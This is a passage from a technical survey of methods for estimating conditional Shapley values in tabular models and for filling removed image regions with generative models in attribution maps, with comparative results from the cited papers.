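A regression that predicts the model's output from $x_S$ with the smallest possible squared error therefore returns $v(S)$. To fit one, an analyst runs the model once on each training record and regresses its outputs on the columns in $S$. To explain a new record, the analyst enters its values for those columns and uses the regression's prediction as the estimate of $v(S)$. The explained model runs only on real records, so its behaviour on unrealistic inputs cannot affect the result.

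The regression predicts the model's output rather than the true label. Frye and colleagues, however, trained their forests on subsets of the drug survey's features to predict LSD use itself.

The regression must be flexible enough to follow the conditional average. The earlier model outputs 1 for anyone over 100 kg, and height and weight have a correlation of 0.6. For someone 190 cm tall, the correct value is 0.16, but a straight line fitted to the outputs would give 0.09. For someone 160 cm tall, the line would give a slightly negative value. More data would not help, because the true average is a curved function of height.

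### One regression per coalition, or one for all of them

The most direct approach fits a separate regression for each coalition except the empty and full ones, which means 254 regressions for 8 features and 16,382 for 14.

The alternative is a single surrogate that accepts any partial input. Most regression models need an input of fixed length, so the surrogate needs some way to represent missing features. In their 2023 comparison, Olsen and colleagues replace each removed value with zero and add one indicator column per feature, which is 1 if the feature is missing. A single record with three features then becomes six training rows:

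| Known features | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Missing 1 | Missing 2 | Missing 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $f(x)$ |
| 2 | 0 | $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $f(x)$ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | $f(x)$ |
| 1 and 2 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $f(x)$ |
| 1 and 3 | $x_1$ | 0 | $x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | $f(x)$ |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $f(x)$ |

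The indicators let the surrogate distinguish a missing value from a real zero. Filling missing values with zeros is harmless here because the surrogate is trained on such rows and the explained model never receives them. All six rows have the same target, the model's output on the complete record. Under squared error, the best prediction for each pattern of known values is again the conditional average of that output.

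The table grows quickly with the number of features. A thousand records become 254,000 rows with 8 features and 65.5 million with 16. A neural network can be trained without building the full table by drawing a random coalition each time it trains on a record. Frye and colleagues train their surrogate this way, drawing coalitions with the probabilities in the Shapley formula and marking missing values with −1. Olsen and colleagues instead made every coalition equally likely, trained on each coalition together with its complement, and added the indicator columns. Their version was more accurate in most of their experiments.

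### Learning the Shapley values themselves

Even with a good surrogate, each explanation requires values of $v(S)$ for many coalitions. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains a second network, the explainer, that outputs all of a record's Shapley values in one pass.

FastSHAP builds on the weighted regression behind Kernel SHAP, which finds the scores whose sums best match $v(S)$ across coalitions. Kernel SHAP solves that regression separately for each record. FastSHAP instead makes the scores the output of a network $\phi(x;\theta)$ and trains it on many records to minimize

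$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S \sim \pi}\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\pi$ draws coalitions in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights and the scores must add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$. The network never sees a correct Shapley value during training. It learns from individual coalitions, and the scores that minimize the loss are the Shapley values.

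Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP was accurate on tabular and image data, and orders of magnitude faster than methods that start from scratch for each record. It has to be trained first, so the speedup matters most when there are many predictions to explain.

FastSHAP works with either value function. For conditional values, a surrogate can supply $v(S)$ during training, but then the explainer also learns the surrogate's errors.

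### Scoring estimates when the truth is unknown

The squared difference between $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$ can rank regressions as well as samplers. For $N$ test records, the score is

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{2^d - 2}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x^{(i)}) - \hat v(S, x^{(i)})\big)^2,$$

where the first sum covers every coalition except the empty and full ones. Frye and colleagues introduced a version that weights coalitions as the Shapley formula does. The score is useful because, on average over the data,

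$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \hat v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(v - \hat v)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - v)^2\big].$$

The last term is the part of the model's output that the known features cannot determine. It is the same for every method, so a lower score means a smaller error in $v(S)$.

Frye and colleagues used the score to compare marginal sampling, their autoencoder and their surrogate on four datasets:

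| Data | Marginal sampling | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | not available |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | not available |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | not available |

On the drug survey, the surrogate closed almost all of the gap between marginal sampling and exact matching, while the autoencoder closed about half of it.

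The surrogate has an advantage in this test because it trains on the same squared error that the score measures, while the autoencoder learns the whole distribution of the missing features. The surrogate's score also varied less over ten training runs on the abalone data, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 compared with 0.0009 for the autoencoder. It needed about a tenth as many model evaluations to reach the same precision. But each surrogate explains only one model, while the autoencoder can be used for every model that uses the same data.

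$\mathrm{MSE}_v$ measures how well a method estimates $v(S)$, not whether conditional attributions are faithful. In simulations where the true Shapley values were known, Olsen and colleagues found that $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ was roughly linearly related to the average error of the estimated Shapley values, and that the two measures gave very similar rankings of the methods.

### Comparing samplers with regressions

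The same researchers ran the broadest comparison of these approaches. Their simulations used eight Gaussian features, 1,000 training records and 250 predictions to explain. They varied the correlation between neighbouring features from 0 to 0.9, and the model being explained from a plain linear formula to smooth curves with interactions.

Gaussian and copula samplers were usually the most accurate, since the data matched their assumptions. When the data came from a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, the sampler designed for it did best and the autoencoder usually came second. Separate regressions improved relative to other methods as correlation rose. Surrogates were generally less accurate than separate regressions.

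A regression worked best when it had the same form as the explained model. Separate linear regressions were the most accurate method for a linear model with correlated features, but did poorly once the model included interactions. Regressions that add up one curve per feature handled curved effects well, but also did worse than other methods when there were interactions. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up curves of weighted combinations of features, could represent both curved effects and interactions.

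The pattern was the same on real data. The table gives $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ for four datasets. The explained models were a projection pursuit regression for abalone age, a linear model built on principal components for diabetes progression, a random forest for red wine quality, and boosted trees for census income (the Adult dataset). Scores are comparable only within a column, because the models' outputs have different scales. The abalone scores also differ in scale from those of Frye and colleagues, whose model predicted a probability.

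| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Autoencoder | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.581 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
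| Neural surrogate | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

For both the random forest and the boosted trees, the best explanations came from a regression of the same type as the model. For abalone, projection pursuit came within half a percent of the autoencoder. On the Adult data, where the numerical features were almost uncorrelated, the neural surrogate and the linear regressions scored worse than marginal sampling. A poor estimate of the conditional average can be less accurate than one that ignores the dependence between features.

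The comparison somewhat favors the regressions in accuracy, because the researchers tuned many of their settings but used default settings for the samplers.

The two approaches also differ in where their computing time goes. The table shows processor times for one of the simulations, in which the explained model had smooth curves and interactions.

| Method | Fitting | Explaining 250 predictions |
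|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sampler | almost none | 37 min |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 s | 14 min |
| Autoencoder | 56 s | 38 min |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1 min 39 s | 0.3 s |
| Separate random forests | 59 min | 5 s |
| Surrogate with boosted trees | 39 s | 0.4 s |
| Neural surrogate | 7 h 32 min | 2 s |

Samplers are slow mainly because they run the explained model so many times. The Gaussian sampler used 250 draws for each of 254 coalitions for each of 250 predictions, which required 15,875,000 model runs. These took about 35 minutes for this model but would take about 3 seconds for a linear one. The regressions ran the explained model only 1,000 times, once per training record.

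Olsen and colleagues recommend regressions for systems that must explain predictions as soon as they make them, because the developer can fit the regressions in advance. A sampler is better suited to explaining several models trained on the same data, because its samples do not depend on the model. If the data distribution is unknown, they suggest using an autoencoder or a similar sampler, or fitting separate regressions of the same form as the explained model.

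Separate regressions become impractical as the number of features grows. For the 14 features of the Adult data, boosted trees took 35 days of processor time and random forests 98 days. Surrogates trained on the full augmented table ran out of memory because it had 491 million rows.

### A pretrained model for tables

Much of this computation goes into training thousands of regressions. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, needs no training on the user's table because its developers trained it in advance on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a complete training table and the new records as a single input, and predicts their outcomes without changing its weights. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses it to estimate $v(S)$.

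Their main design follows the separate-regression approach. For each coalition $S$, TabPFN receives the columns in $S$ as features and the explained model's outputs as the target. This design can explain any kind of model.

They also tried TabPFN as a surrogate. In the simplest setup, it receives the complete training table, and only the records to be explained have missing values. This worked badly. One version of TabPFN scored 7.3 on the abalone data, not much better than marginal sampling. The researchers suspect that tables with entire columns missing were rare in TabPFN's own training data.

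Giving TabPFN examples with missing features worked much better, but the versions used accept at most 50,000 rows. Divided among 254 coalitions, that is about 197 examples per coalition, and with 14 features it is only about three. Using a separate table for each coalition size allowed more examples per coalition and improved the results. On the abalone data, this variant scored 1.175, better than any earlier method, but it took more than two and a half hours, compared with about four minutes for the separate approach. A surrogate normally saves time by avoiding thousands of training runs, but TabPFN doesn't need those runs, and larger tables make each prediction slower.

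For each dataset, the next table compares the best-scoring earlier method with the separate approach, using the version of TabPFN that did best overall. That version averages eight passes through the network. The times are not directly comparable because the earlier methods ran on CPUs and TabPFN ran on a GPU.

| Data | Best earlier method | Score | Time | TabPFN score | TabPFN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
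| Abalone | Autoencoder | 1.180 | 11 h 48 min | 1.142 | 4 min |
| Diabetes | Linear regressions | 0.126 | 2 s | 0.125 | 14 min |
| Wine | Random forests | 0.071 | 9 h 21 min | 0.129 | 29 min |
| Adult | Boosted trees | 0.026 | 35 days | 0.029 | 3 days |

The gain on the abalone data is modest, about 3% in the score. The contrast between 12 hours and 4 minutes also makes TabPFN look more exceptional than it is, because projection pursuit scored 1.185 in three and a half minutes on an ordinary processor. On the diabetes data, linear regressions took two seconds and scored almost exactly the same as TabPFN. TabPFN's practical advantage is that the user doesn't have to guess which kind of regression will suit the model.

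TabPFN loses that advantage on the wine data, where it does much worse than the tree-based methods, although Olsen and Christensen describe it as slightly worse. Random forests halved the score of marginal sampling, from 0.145 to 0.071. Four of the six TabPFN variants scored between 0.142 and 0.145, almost no improvement on marginal sampling. Even borrowing values from similar records did much better, at 0.088.

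The other two variants, at 0.129 and 0.130, used a version of TabPFN that had also been trained on real datasets, possibly including this one. Olsen and Christensen expect any overlap to have little effect, because TabPFN would have learned to predict wine quality, not the output of the forest being explained. But that forest also predicts wine quality, so the two targets are related.

In simulations with smooth models, TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods, though the Gaussian samplers still beat it on Gaussian data. It did worse when the explained model was a random forest, probably because a random forest's output changes in jumps and TabPFN is better at following smooth functions. A single TabPFN pass was almost as accurate as the average of eight and reduced the total time from 210 to 64 seconds.

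### How hard the exact scores are to compute

For $N$ predictions and $K$ draws per coalition, a sampler runs the explained model about $N \times K \times 2^d$ times. Regression removes the factor $K$ and replaces the explained model with a faster one, but the factor $2^d$ remains. Whether a better algorithm could avoid that factor depends on the model, the data distribution and the value function.

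Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, begin with independent features, for which marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same. They prove that computing these values is then as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction follows from the efficiency axiom, because the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has them can calculate the average.

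The other direction shows how to avoid listing the coalitions. Suppose the features are yes-or-no, and fix the feature being scored at its known value. Let each of the other $d - 1$ features keep its known value with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise take a random value from its usual distribution. The known features now form a random coalition, whose probability depends only on its size. If $v_k$ is the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of size $k$, the model's average output $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ satisfies

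$$(1+z)^{d-1}\,\mathbb{E}_z[f] = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} z^k\, v_k.$$

Computing this average for $d$ different values of $z$ gives $d$ linear equations, which determine every $v_k$. Repeating the procedure with the scored feature at its other value gives the remaining values in the Shapley formula. This requires about $2d$ averages instead of $2^d$ coalitions, so 20 features require about 40 averages instead of about a million coalitions.

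This makes exact scores fast for linear regressions, decision trees and sums of trees, whose average outputs are easy to compute. It doesn't help with logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing its average output is #P-hard, even when every combination of feature values is equally likely. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and one could also be used to count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The difficulty comes from the curve that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Explaining the log odds instead makes the model linear and the problem easy.

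Dependence between features can make Shapley values hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others, as a disease might cause several symptoms, and the others are independent given its value. The model returns the value of that one feature. Bayes' rule quickly gives $v(S)$ for any single coalition, yet deciding whether the feature's Shapley value exceeds a given number is NP-hard. The difficulty in this case lies entirely in combining so many coalitions, so a regression that makes each $v(S)$ quick to compute doesn't remove it.

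The same is true when the data distribution is the list of records in a dataset. One pass through the records gives any single $v(S)$ by exact matching, but computing the Shapley values is #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no modification would let Tree SHAP compute exact conditional values over such a distribution in polynomial time, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP's scores on the drug survey roughly followed the marginal ones.

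Marginal values are sometimes much easier to compute than conditional values. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show how to compute marginal values in polynomial time for linear regressions, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. This holds both when the distribution is a list of records and when it is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each value. Conditional values are hard to compute in both cases. The same contrast holds between conditional values and values computed with a single baseline.

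For other models, changing the value function doesn't help. Marzouk and colleagues prove that all three versions are hard for several kinds of neural network and for tree ensembles that choose a class by vote.

These theorems concern exact scores and the worst case as the number of features grows. One can still list all 16,384 coalitions of 14 features, or estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions, though such estimates need a measure of their uncertainty.

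### Confidence intervals for importance over a dataset

Gnasso's confidence intervals for importance over a dataset start from a coalition value based on the squared error in $\mathrm{MSE}_v$:

$$V(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - v(S))^2\big].$$

With no features known, $V$ is minus the variance of the model's output, and with all features known, it is zero. The Shapley values of $V$ therefore divide the variance of the output among the features.

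The method splits the data into three parts. For each part, it fits a Gaussian copula to the other two and uses that copula to draw missing values. It estimates every feature's importance for each record, averaging over 30 random orders of adding the features. A feature's overall importance is the mean of its estimates across all records, and their spread gives the standard error. Keeping the records separate from the data used to fit the copula prevents overfitting from distorting the estimates.

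To test the intervals on dependent features, Gnasso made two of five features correlated and simulated 60 datasets of 500 records at each level of correlation. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true importance.

| Correlation | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

When features are nearly interchangeable, small errors in the fitted copula have large effects, and the standard error understates them. The copula had the right form in this experiment, so a wrong distribution did not cause the loss of coverage, and adding more records did not restore it. The intervals are therefore least reliable when features are strongly dependent, which is also when conditional values differ most from marginal ones. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the correlated features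 as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

Coverage is worse when the copula is wrong. In another simulation, two features moved together mainly at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot represent. Coverage for those features was 80% and 88%.

Conditional values also credit features the model ignores, so a significant result doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Gnasso tested the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$, where $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but does not appear in the formula. On its own, $x_2$ explains 64% of the variance of $2x_1$, or 2.56 out of 4. It adds nothing once $x_1$ is known, so its importance is the average of 2.56 and 0, or 1.28. The interval for $x_2$ excluded zero in all 60 simulated datasets, compared with only 5% when using marginal values, for which the true importance of $x_2$ is zero.

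Gnasso also applied the method to boosted trees that predicted the strength of concrete from its age and seven ingredients. All eight features were significant after a correction for multiple tests, with age, cement and water the most important. In a model of Californian house prices, all eight features were again significant, and median income was 2.9 times as important as the next feature. The other features included the numbers of rooms, bedrooms and households in each district, which rise and fall together. Given the simulations, their intervals are probably too narrow.

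## Filling in image regions with generative models

Methods for tables work with tens of columns, but even a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. Image methods therefore score regions instead of individual pixels, and many remove only one region at a time. A pixel can usually be predicted well from its neighbours, so a generative model can often fill the gap convincingly. But a very good fill can hide the importance of the region it replaced.

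### Averaging over plausible patches

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, slide a 10-by-10 window over the image. At each position, they fill the window ten times with pixels sampled to fit its surroundings, run the classifier on each version, and average the probabilities of the class of interest. If the original probability is $p$ and the average is $\bar p$, the window's score is the drop in log odds:

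$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a score of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$. The windows overlap, so each pixel gets the average score of the windows that contain it.

The distribution of whole photographs was too complicated to model, so Zintgraf and colleagues simplified the problem in two ways. A pixel depends mostly on its close neighbours, so they conditioned only on the other pixels in a 14-by-14 patch around the window. Neighbouring pixels are also related in much the same way everywhere in a photograph, so they used a single Gaussian model of such patches for every position.

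They compared this with marginal sampling, which copies the window's contents from the same place in other images. The conditional scores were more concentrated on the object. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. With conditional sampling, a pixel scores highly only if the classifier relies on it and it is hard to predict from its neighbours.

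A Gaussian model can continue a texture but cannot draw an object. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that the same patch can mean different things in different scenes, which a model of small patches does not account for. The method is also slow. A 224-by-224 image has 46,225 window positions, so ten fills at each require 462,250 runs of the classifier. Analyzing one image took 20 minutes with AlexNet, a small network by later standards, and 70 minutes with the larger VGG network.

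*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) keeps the averaging but divides the image into fewer regions and allows any generative model to fill them. For handwritten digits, it used about 50 regions and 600 fills from a variational autoencoder. The scores highlighted strokes as well as the blank areas characteristic of a 4 or a 5.

Removing one region at a time leaves most of the image for the generative model to work from. Shapley values also require fills for coalitions in which almost everything is missing, and Blücher and colleagues point out that generative models do much worse on these. But when regions are removed one at a time, two that carry the same information can both score near zero, so PredDiff adds a score for pairs of regions. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two independent yes-or-no features is 1, and each feature is 1 half the time. On the input (1,1), removing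 either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the average output to 0.75, so the pair gets a score of 0.25.

Blücher and colleagues also warn that methods using a single fill per region may be unreliable. For example, 70% of the plausible fills for a hole in a photograph of a dog might show lawn and 30% might show the dog. If the classifier's probability of "dog" is 0.1 with lawn and 0.9 with the dog, the conditional average is 0.34. A single fill would give either 0.1 or 0.9, and neither is close to that average.

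### Learning which region to fill

A sliding window can't find two distant regions that matter together. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, search for the important region directly with a method called FIDO. It learns a mask, which marks the pixels to keep and the pixels to replace:

1. Give every pixel a 50% chance of being replaced.
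2. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities and fill the gaps in each with a generative model.
3. Run the classifier on the filled images and adjust the probabilities towards masks that better meet the objective.
4. Repeat for 300 batches. The final probabilities are the attribution map.

An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi learned a continuous mask that could partially blur a pixel. A generative model must be given the exact set of missing pixels, so FIDO draws all-or-nothing masks and uses a smooth approximation of them to compute gradients. To prevent speckled maps, FIDO learns a coarse 56-by-56 grid, enlarges it to the image's size, and penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels.

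The search can have either of two objectives. The deletion objective is to find the smallest region that the generative model can replace to make the classifier lose confidence in the class. The preservation objective is to find the smallest region that keeps the classifier confident when the generative model replaces everything else.

Chang and colleagues found more stray marks in maps from the deletion objective than in those from the preservation objective. Their classifier distinguishes 1,000 classes, so there are many ways to lower the probability of any one class, and the search can exploit odd pixel patterns much as an adversarial attack does. Raising the probability of a particular class by accident is harder. They therefore used the preservation objective in their other experiments, where they compared six ways of filling the gaps on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large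 collection of labelled photographs.

| Infill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the dataset | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blurred original | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Lower is better in both columns. To compute the localisation error, the researchers draw a box around the highlighted pixels and count how often it overlaps a hand-labelled box by less than half of their combined area. For the saliency metric, they crop the image to the box and enlarge the crop. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image, counted as at least 5%, minus the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the crop. Small crops that the classifier still recognizes therefore score best.

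The generative adversarial network, a generator trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, came last on localisation but first on the other measure. It highlighted small, distinctive parts of objects, which are enough for a classifier to recognize but don't fill a box around the whole object. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that an explanation need not cover the object. But a centred box covering half the image had a localisation error of 46.9%, lower than five of the six infills.

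In another test, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels first and counted how many replacements it took to lower the classifier's score. The adversarial network needed the fewest, but it had an advantage because they also used it to replace the pixels in the test. The autoencoder and the local average didn't have this advantage, and they still needed fewer replacements than blurring and random colours.

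### An inpainter inside three existing methods

FIDO changes both the search and the fill, so its results don't isolate the benefit of realistic fills. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) kept three attribution methods and changed only how the removed regions were filled. They used an inpainter, a network trained to fill holes in images. It was the same one used in the version of FIDO that scored best on the saliency metric.

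The methods were occlusion with a 29-by-29 grey patch, LIME with 50 image segments, and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask method. Agarwal and Nguyen redesigned the mask method because adding the inpainter to the original had not made its maps more accurate. The new version starts with an empty mask and adds two pixels at a time until the classifier's probability for the class falls to chance level. They tested the methods on 2,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. The table gives the ImageNet results.

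| Method | Localisation error | With inpainter | Images gained | Deletion score | With inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 59 | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 30 | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Redesigned mask | 24.4% | 24.03% | 7 | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

Every number improved, but some of the gains are very small. The inpainter helped the mask method on a net of about seven images out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. The redesign had already lowered that method's error from 29.35% to 24.4%, about 13 times as much as the inpainter did. A box around the whole image, which uses no explanation, has an error of 38.56% or 39.7% (the paper gives both figures), and the sliding patch with the inpainter did about as well on this test.

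The deletion score measures how slowly the classifier's probability falls as the highest-scoring pixels turn grey, so lower is better. The inpainter improved the score by 11% to 14%. However, this test shows the classifier the same kind of greyed-out image that the inpainter was supposed to avoid. On Places365, the ordinary sliding patch scored 0.2560, worse than a random map at 0.2151, and the inpainter lowered the score to 0.1944.

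FIDO had a localisation error of 27.9% in these tests, compared with 57.0% in the tests by Chang and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different images and different ways of drawing the box. Chang and colleagues highlighted every pixel above a fixed threshold of 0.5, while Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best threshold for each method on 1,000 separate images. Either choice can affect the error far more than changing the infill, so localisation errors from different papers are not comparable.

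In one photograph of a freight car, greying out parts of the background lowered the classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, even though the car was still visible. LIME runs the classifier on hundreds of such images. In a sample of 100,000 greyed-out images, the classifier labelled about a fifth as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). Its labels for inpainted images were spread almost evenly over the classes.

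If the correct class has a probability near zero whichever segments are grey, LIME has little signal to fit, so its scores depend on the random choice of segments. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times per image with different random seeds and compared the maps using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical maps. The inpainter raised the average similarity from 0.553 to 0.647 with 50 segments, and from 0.163 to 0.371 with 150. However, LIME was more stable without the inpainter on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

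For the sliding patch, the researchers measured how much the probability changed when the patch was entirely outside the object's box. The average change was 0.09 with grey patches and 0.04 with inpainted ones. Some of the importance that occlusion gives to backgrounds therefore seems to come from the grey square itself. When they varied the patch size, the inpainted maps were more alike by the similarity index, but their pixel rankings agreed less.

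To test whether the inpainter really removes an object, they cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier that had correctly named 92.3% of the original birds still named 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Blurring and grey leave the bird's outline visible. Noise may also stop the classifier from using the background, so its lower figure doesn't show that it removes the bird better. The classifier can name a bird correctly from the surroundings alone, so nobody knows what figure a perfect removal would produce.

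### Fills that copy or restore the object

An inpainter works well when it has to continue a background behind a missing object. Agarwal and Nguyen also had it fill in 50 photographs of birds from which everything except the bird had been removed. With only the bird as context, the inpainter put feathers and beaks in the background.

FIDO's preservation objective requires this kind of fill, so Agarwal and Nguyen prefer the deletion objective, which Chang and colleagues had rejected because of its stray marks. Both objections can be right, since deletion exposes the classifier's weaknesses and preservation exposes the inpainter's. Better inpainters would help with preservation, but a search could still find odd patterns that confuse the classifier.

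A good inpainter can restore the missing part of an object from the rest, so if a small patch covers the middle of a freight car, the inpainter completes the car and the probability barely changes. That is correct for a conditional value function, because the visible part of the car shows what the hidden part looks like. But a user who reads the map as a list of the pixels the classifier relies on will miss that patch. If each patch is removed alone, the user may miss every patch on the car, and this problem gets worse as generative models improve.

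Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, call these missed pixels false negatives and try to recover them by using knockoffs for the fill. Statisticians use knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of variables, to find out which variables matter. Swapping any of the variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and each knockoff is as weakly correlated with its original as that condition allows.

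An exact knockoff can't solve the problem completely. If the rest of an image fully determines a pixel, the pixel's knockoff must equal the pixel, because swapping the two has to preserve the relationship with the rest of the image. Popescu and colleagues use an autoencoder to generate approximate knockoffs, which can differ more from the original. For a handwritten 3, the knockoff is often an 8, and using it to fill parts of the 3 highlights the blank areas where extra strokes would turn the 3 into an 8.

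They tested the knockoffs in FIDO only on handwritten digits. With the preservation objective and a threshold of 0.5, the average saliency metric (lower is better) was −0.391 for knockoffs and −0.334 for ordinary infill from an autoencoder. The ordinary infill was better for six of the ten digits, and knockoffs had a slightly better average mainly because of 0, 3 and 8. For 3, knockoffs scored −0.340 and the ordinary infill scored 0.739. When the knockoff was another example of the same digit, the map no longer showed what would change the classifier's answer.

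### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To fill a hole, it does this while keeping the known pixels fixed. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared diffusion infill with four simpler options: the average colour, patches from a random training image, colours drawn from the same image, and a classical algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole. They removed increasing numbers of random regions and recorded the classifier's probability for its original answer. The probability fell most slowly with diffusion infill for both ResNet-50 classifiers they tested.

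Patches from other training images did badly, although each came from a real photograph. The classifier received contradictory evidence from the two photographs and could no longer make good use of the remaining original pixels.

A high probability is ambiguous, because a diffusion model that restored the missing object would also produce one. Blücher and colleagues make a more convincing comparison using a vision transformer, which processes an image as a list of patches and can run with some left out, so it needs no infill. The transformer's outputs and internal activations were closely similar whether the missing patches were left out or filled in by a diffusion model. They should have differed more if the diffusion model had often restored information that the transformer could not infer from the remaining patches. However, the experiment removed patches at random, and an attribution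 method may remove precisely those that a diffusion model restores.

The benefit of realistic infill also depends on how the classifier was trained. One of the two ResNet-50 classifiers was trained on heavily altered images, and it classified pictures correctly with high confidence even when grey patches covered much of them. For a classifier like that, grey is a reasonable way to represent removed content, even if it looks strange to people.

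Blücher and colleagues found two weaknesses in diffusion infill. Whatever the model generates belongs to some class, so a single fill can push the classifier towards that class. Averaging over several fills reduces this bias but multiplies the computation. Diffusion infill also worked less well when the removed regions followed the outlines of objects, because new object-shaped pieces were hard to blend into the scene. Square regions were easier to fill, and so were smaller ones.

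Some newer work uses diffusion models to fill regions with specific content. *IBO* (2024) replaces cancerous areas in microscope images with realistic healthy tissue to test explanations of cancer classifiers. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) tests explanations by replacing the highest-scoring patches with Stable Diffusion, a text-prompted model, to try to turn the image into the classifier's second most likely class.

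Both kinds of directed fill measure the effect of a specific change, such as from diseased to healthy tissue. They don't give the conditional average, which would include tumours and the original class whenever they fit the surroundings. Directed fills avoid restoring the object, but the answer depends on which alternative the researcher chooses. The 2025 method is also limited by its generator. Stable Diffusion cannot reliably draw some of ImageNet's fine-grained classes, so the test leaves them out. The test also replaces at most half the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object.

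*DEPICT* uses text-guided diffusion to apply the permutation test to images. It shuffles a concept, such as an object named in the captions, across a dataset, generates images to match, and measures how much worse the classifier performs. The result describes the classifier's behaviour over the whole dataset rather than its answer for one image.

In 2026, *MaskDiME* sped up diffusion models that edit an image to change a classifier's decision. By restricting the edits to regions relevant to the decision, it ran more than 30 times faster than the method it built on. It produces an altered image instead of a score for every region, so the speedup may not carry over to attribution.

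### The cost of filling

Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor. The table uses that speed to estimate how long different methods would take to explain one image, not counting the time to run the classifier.

| Method | Fills per image | Time at 0.2 s per fill |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned mask, two pixels per step | up to 392 | up to 1 min 18 s |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 | 3 min 20 s |
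| Sliding patch, 66 × 66 positions | 4,356 | 15 min |
| PredDiff, 50 regions with 600 fills each | 30,000 | 1 h 40 min |
| Zintgraf and colleagues' windows, 10 fills each | 462,250 | 26 h |

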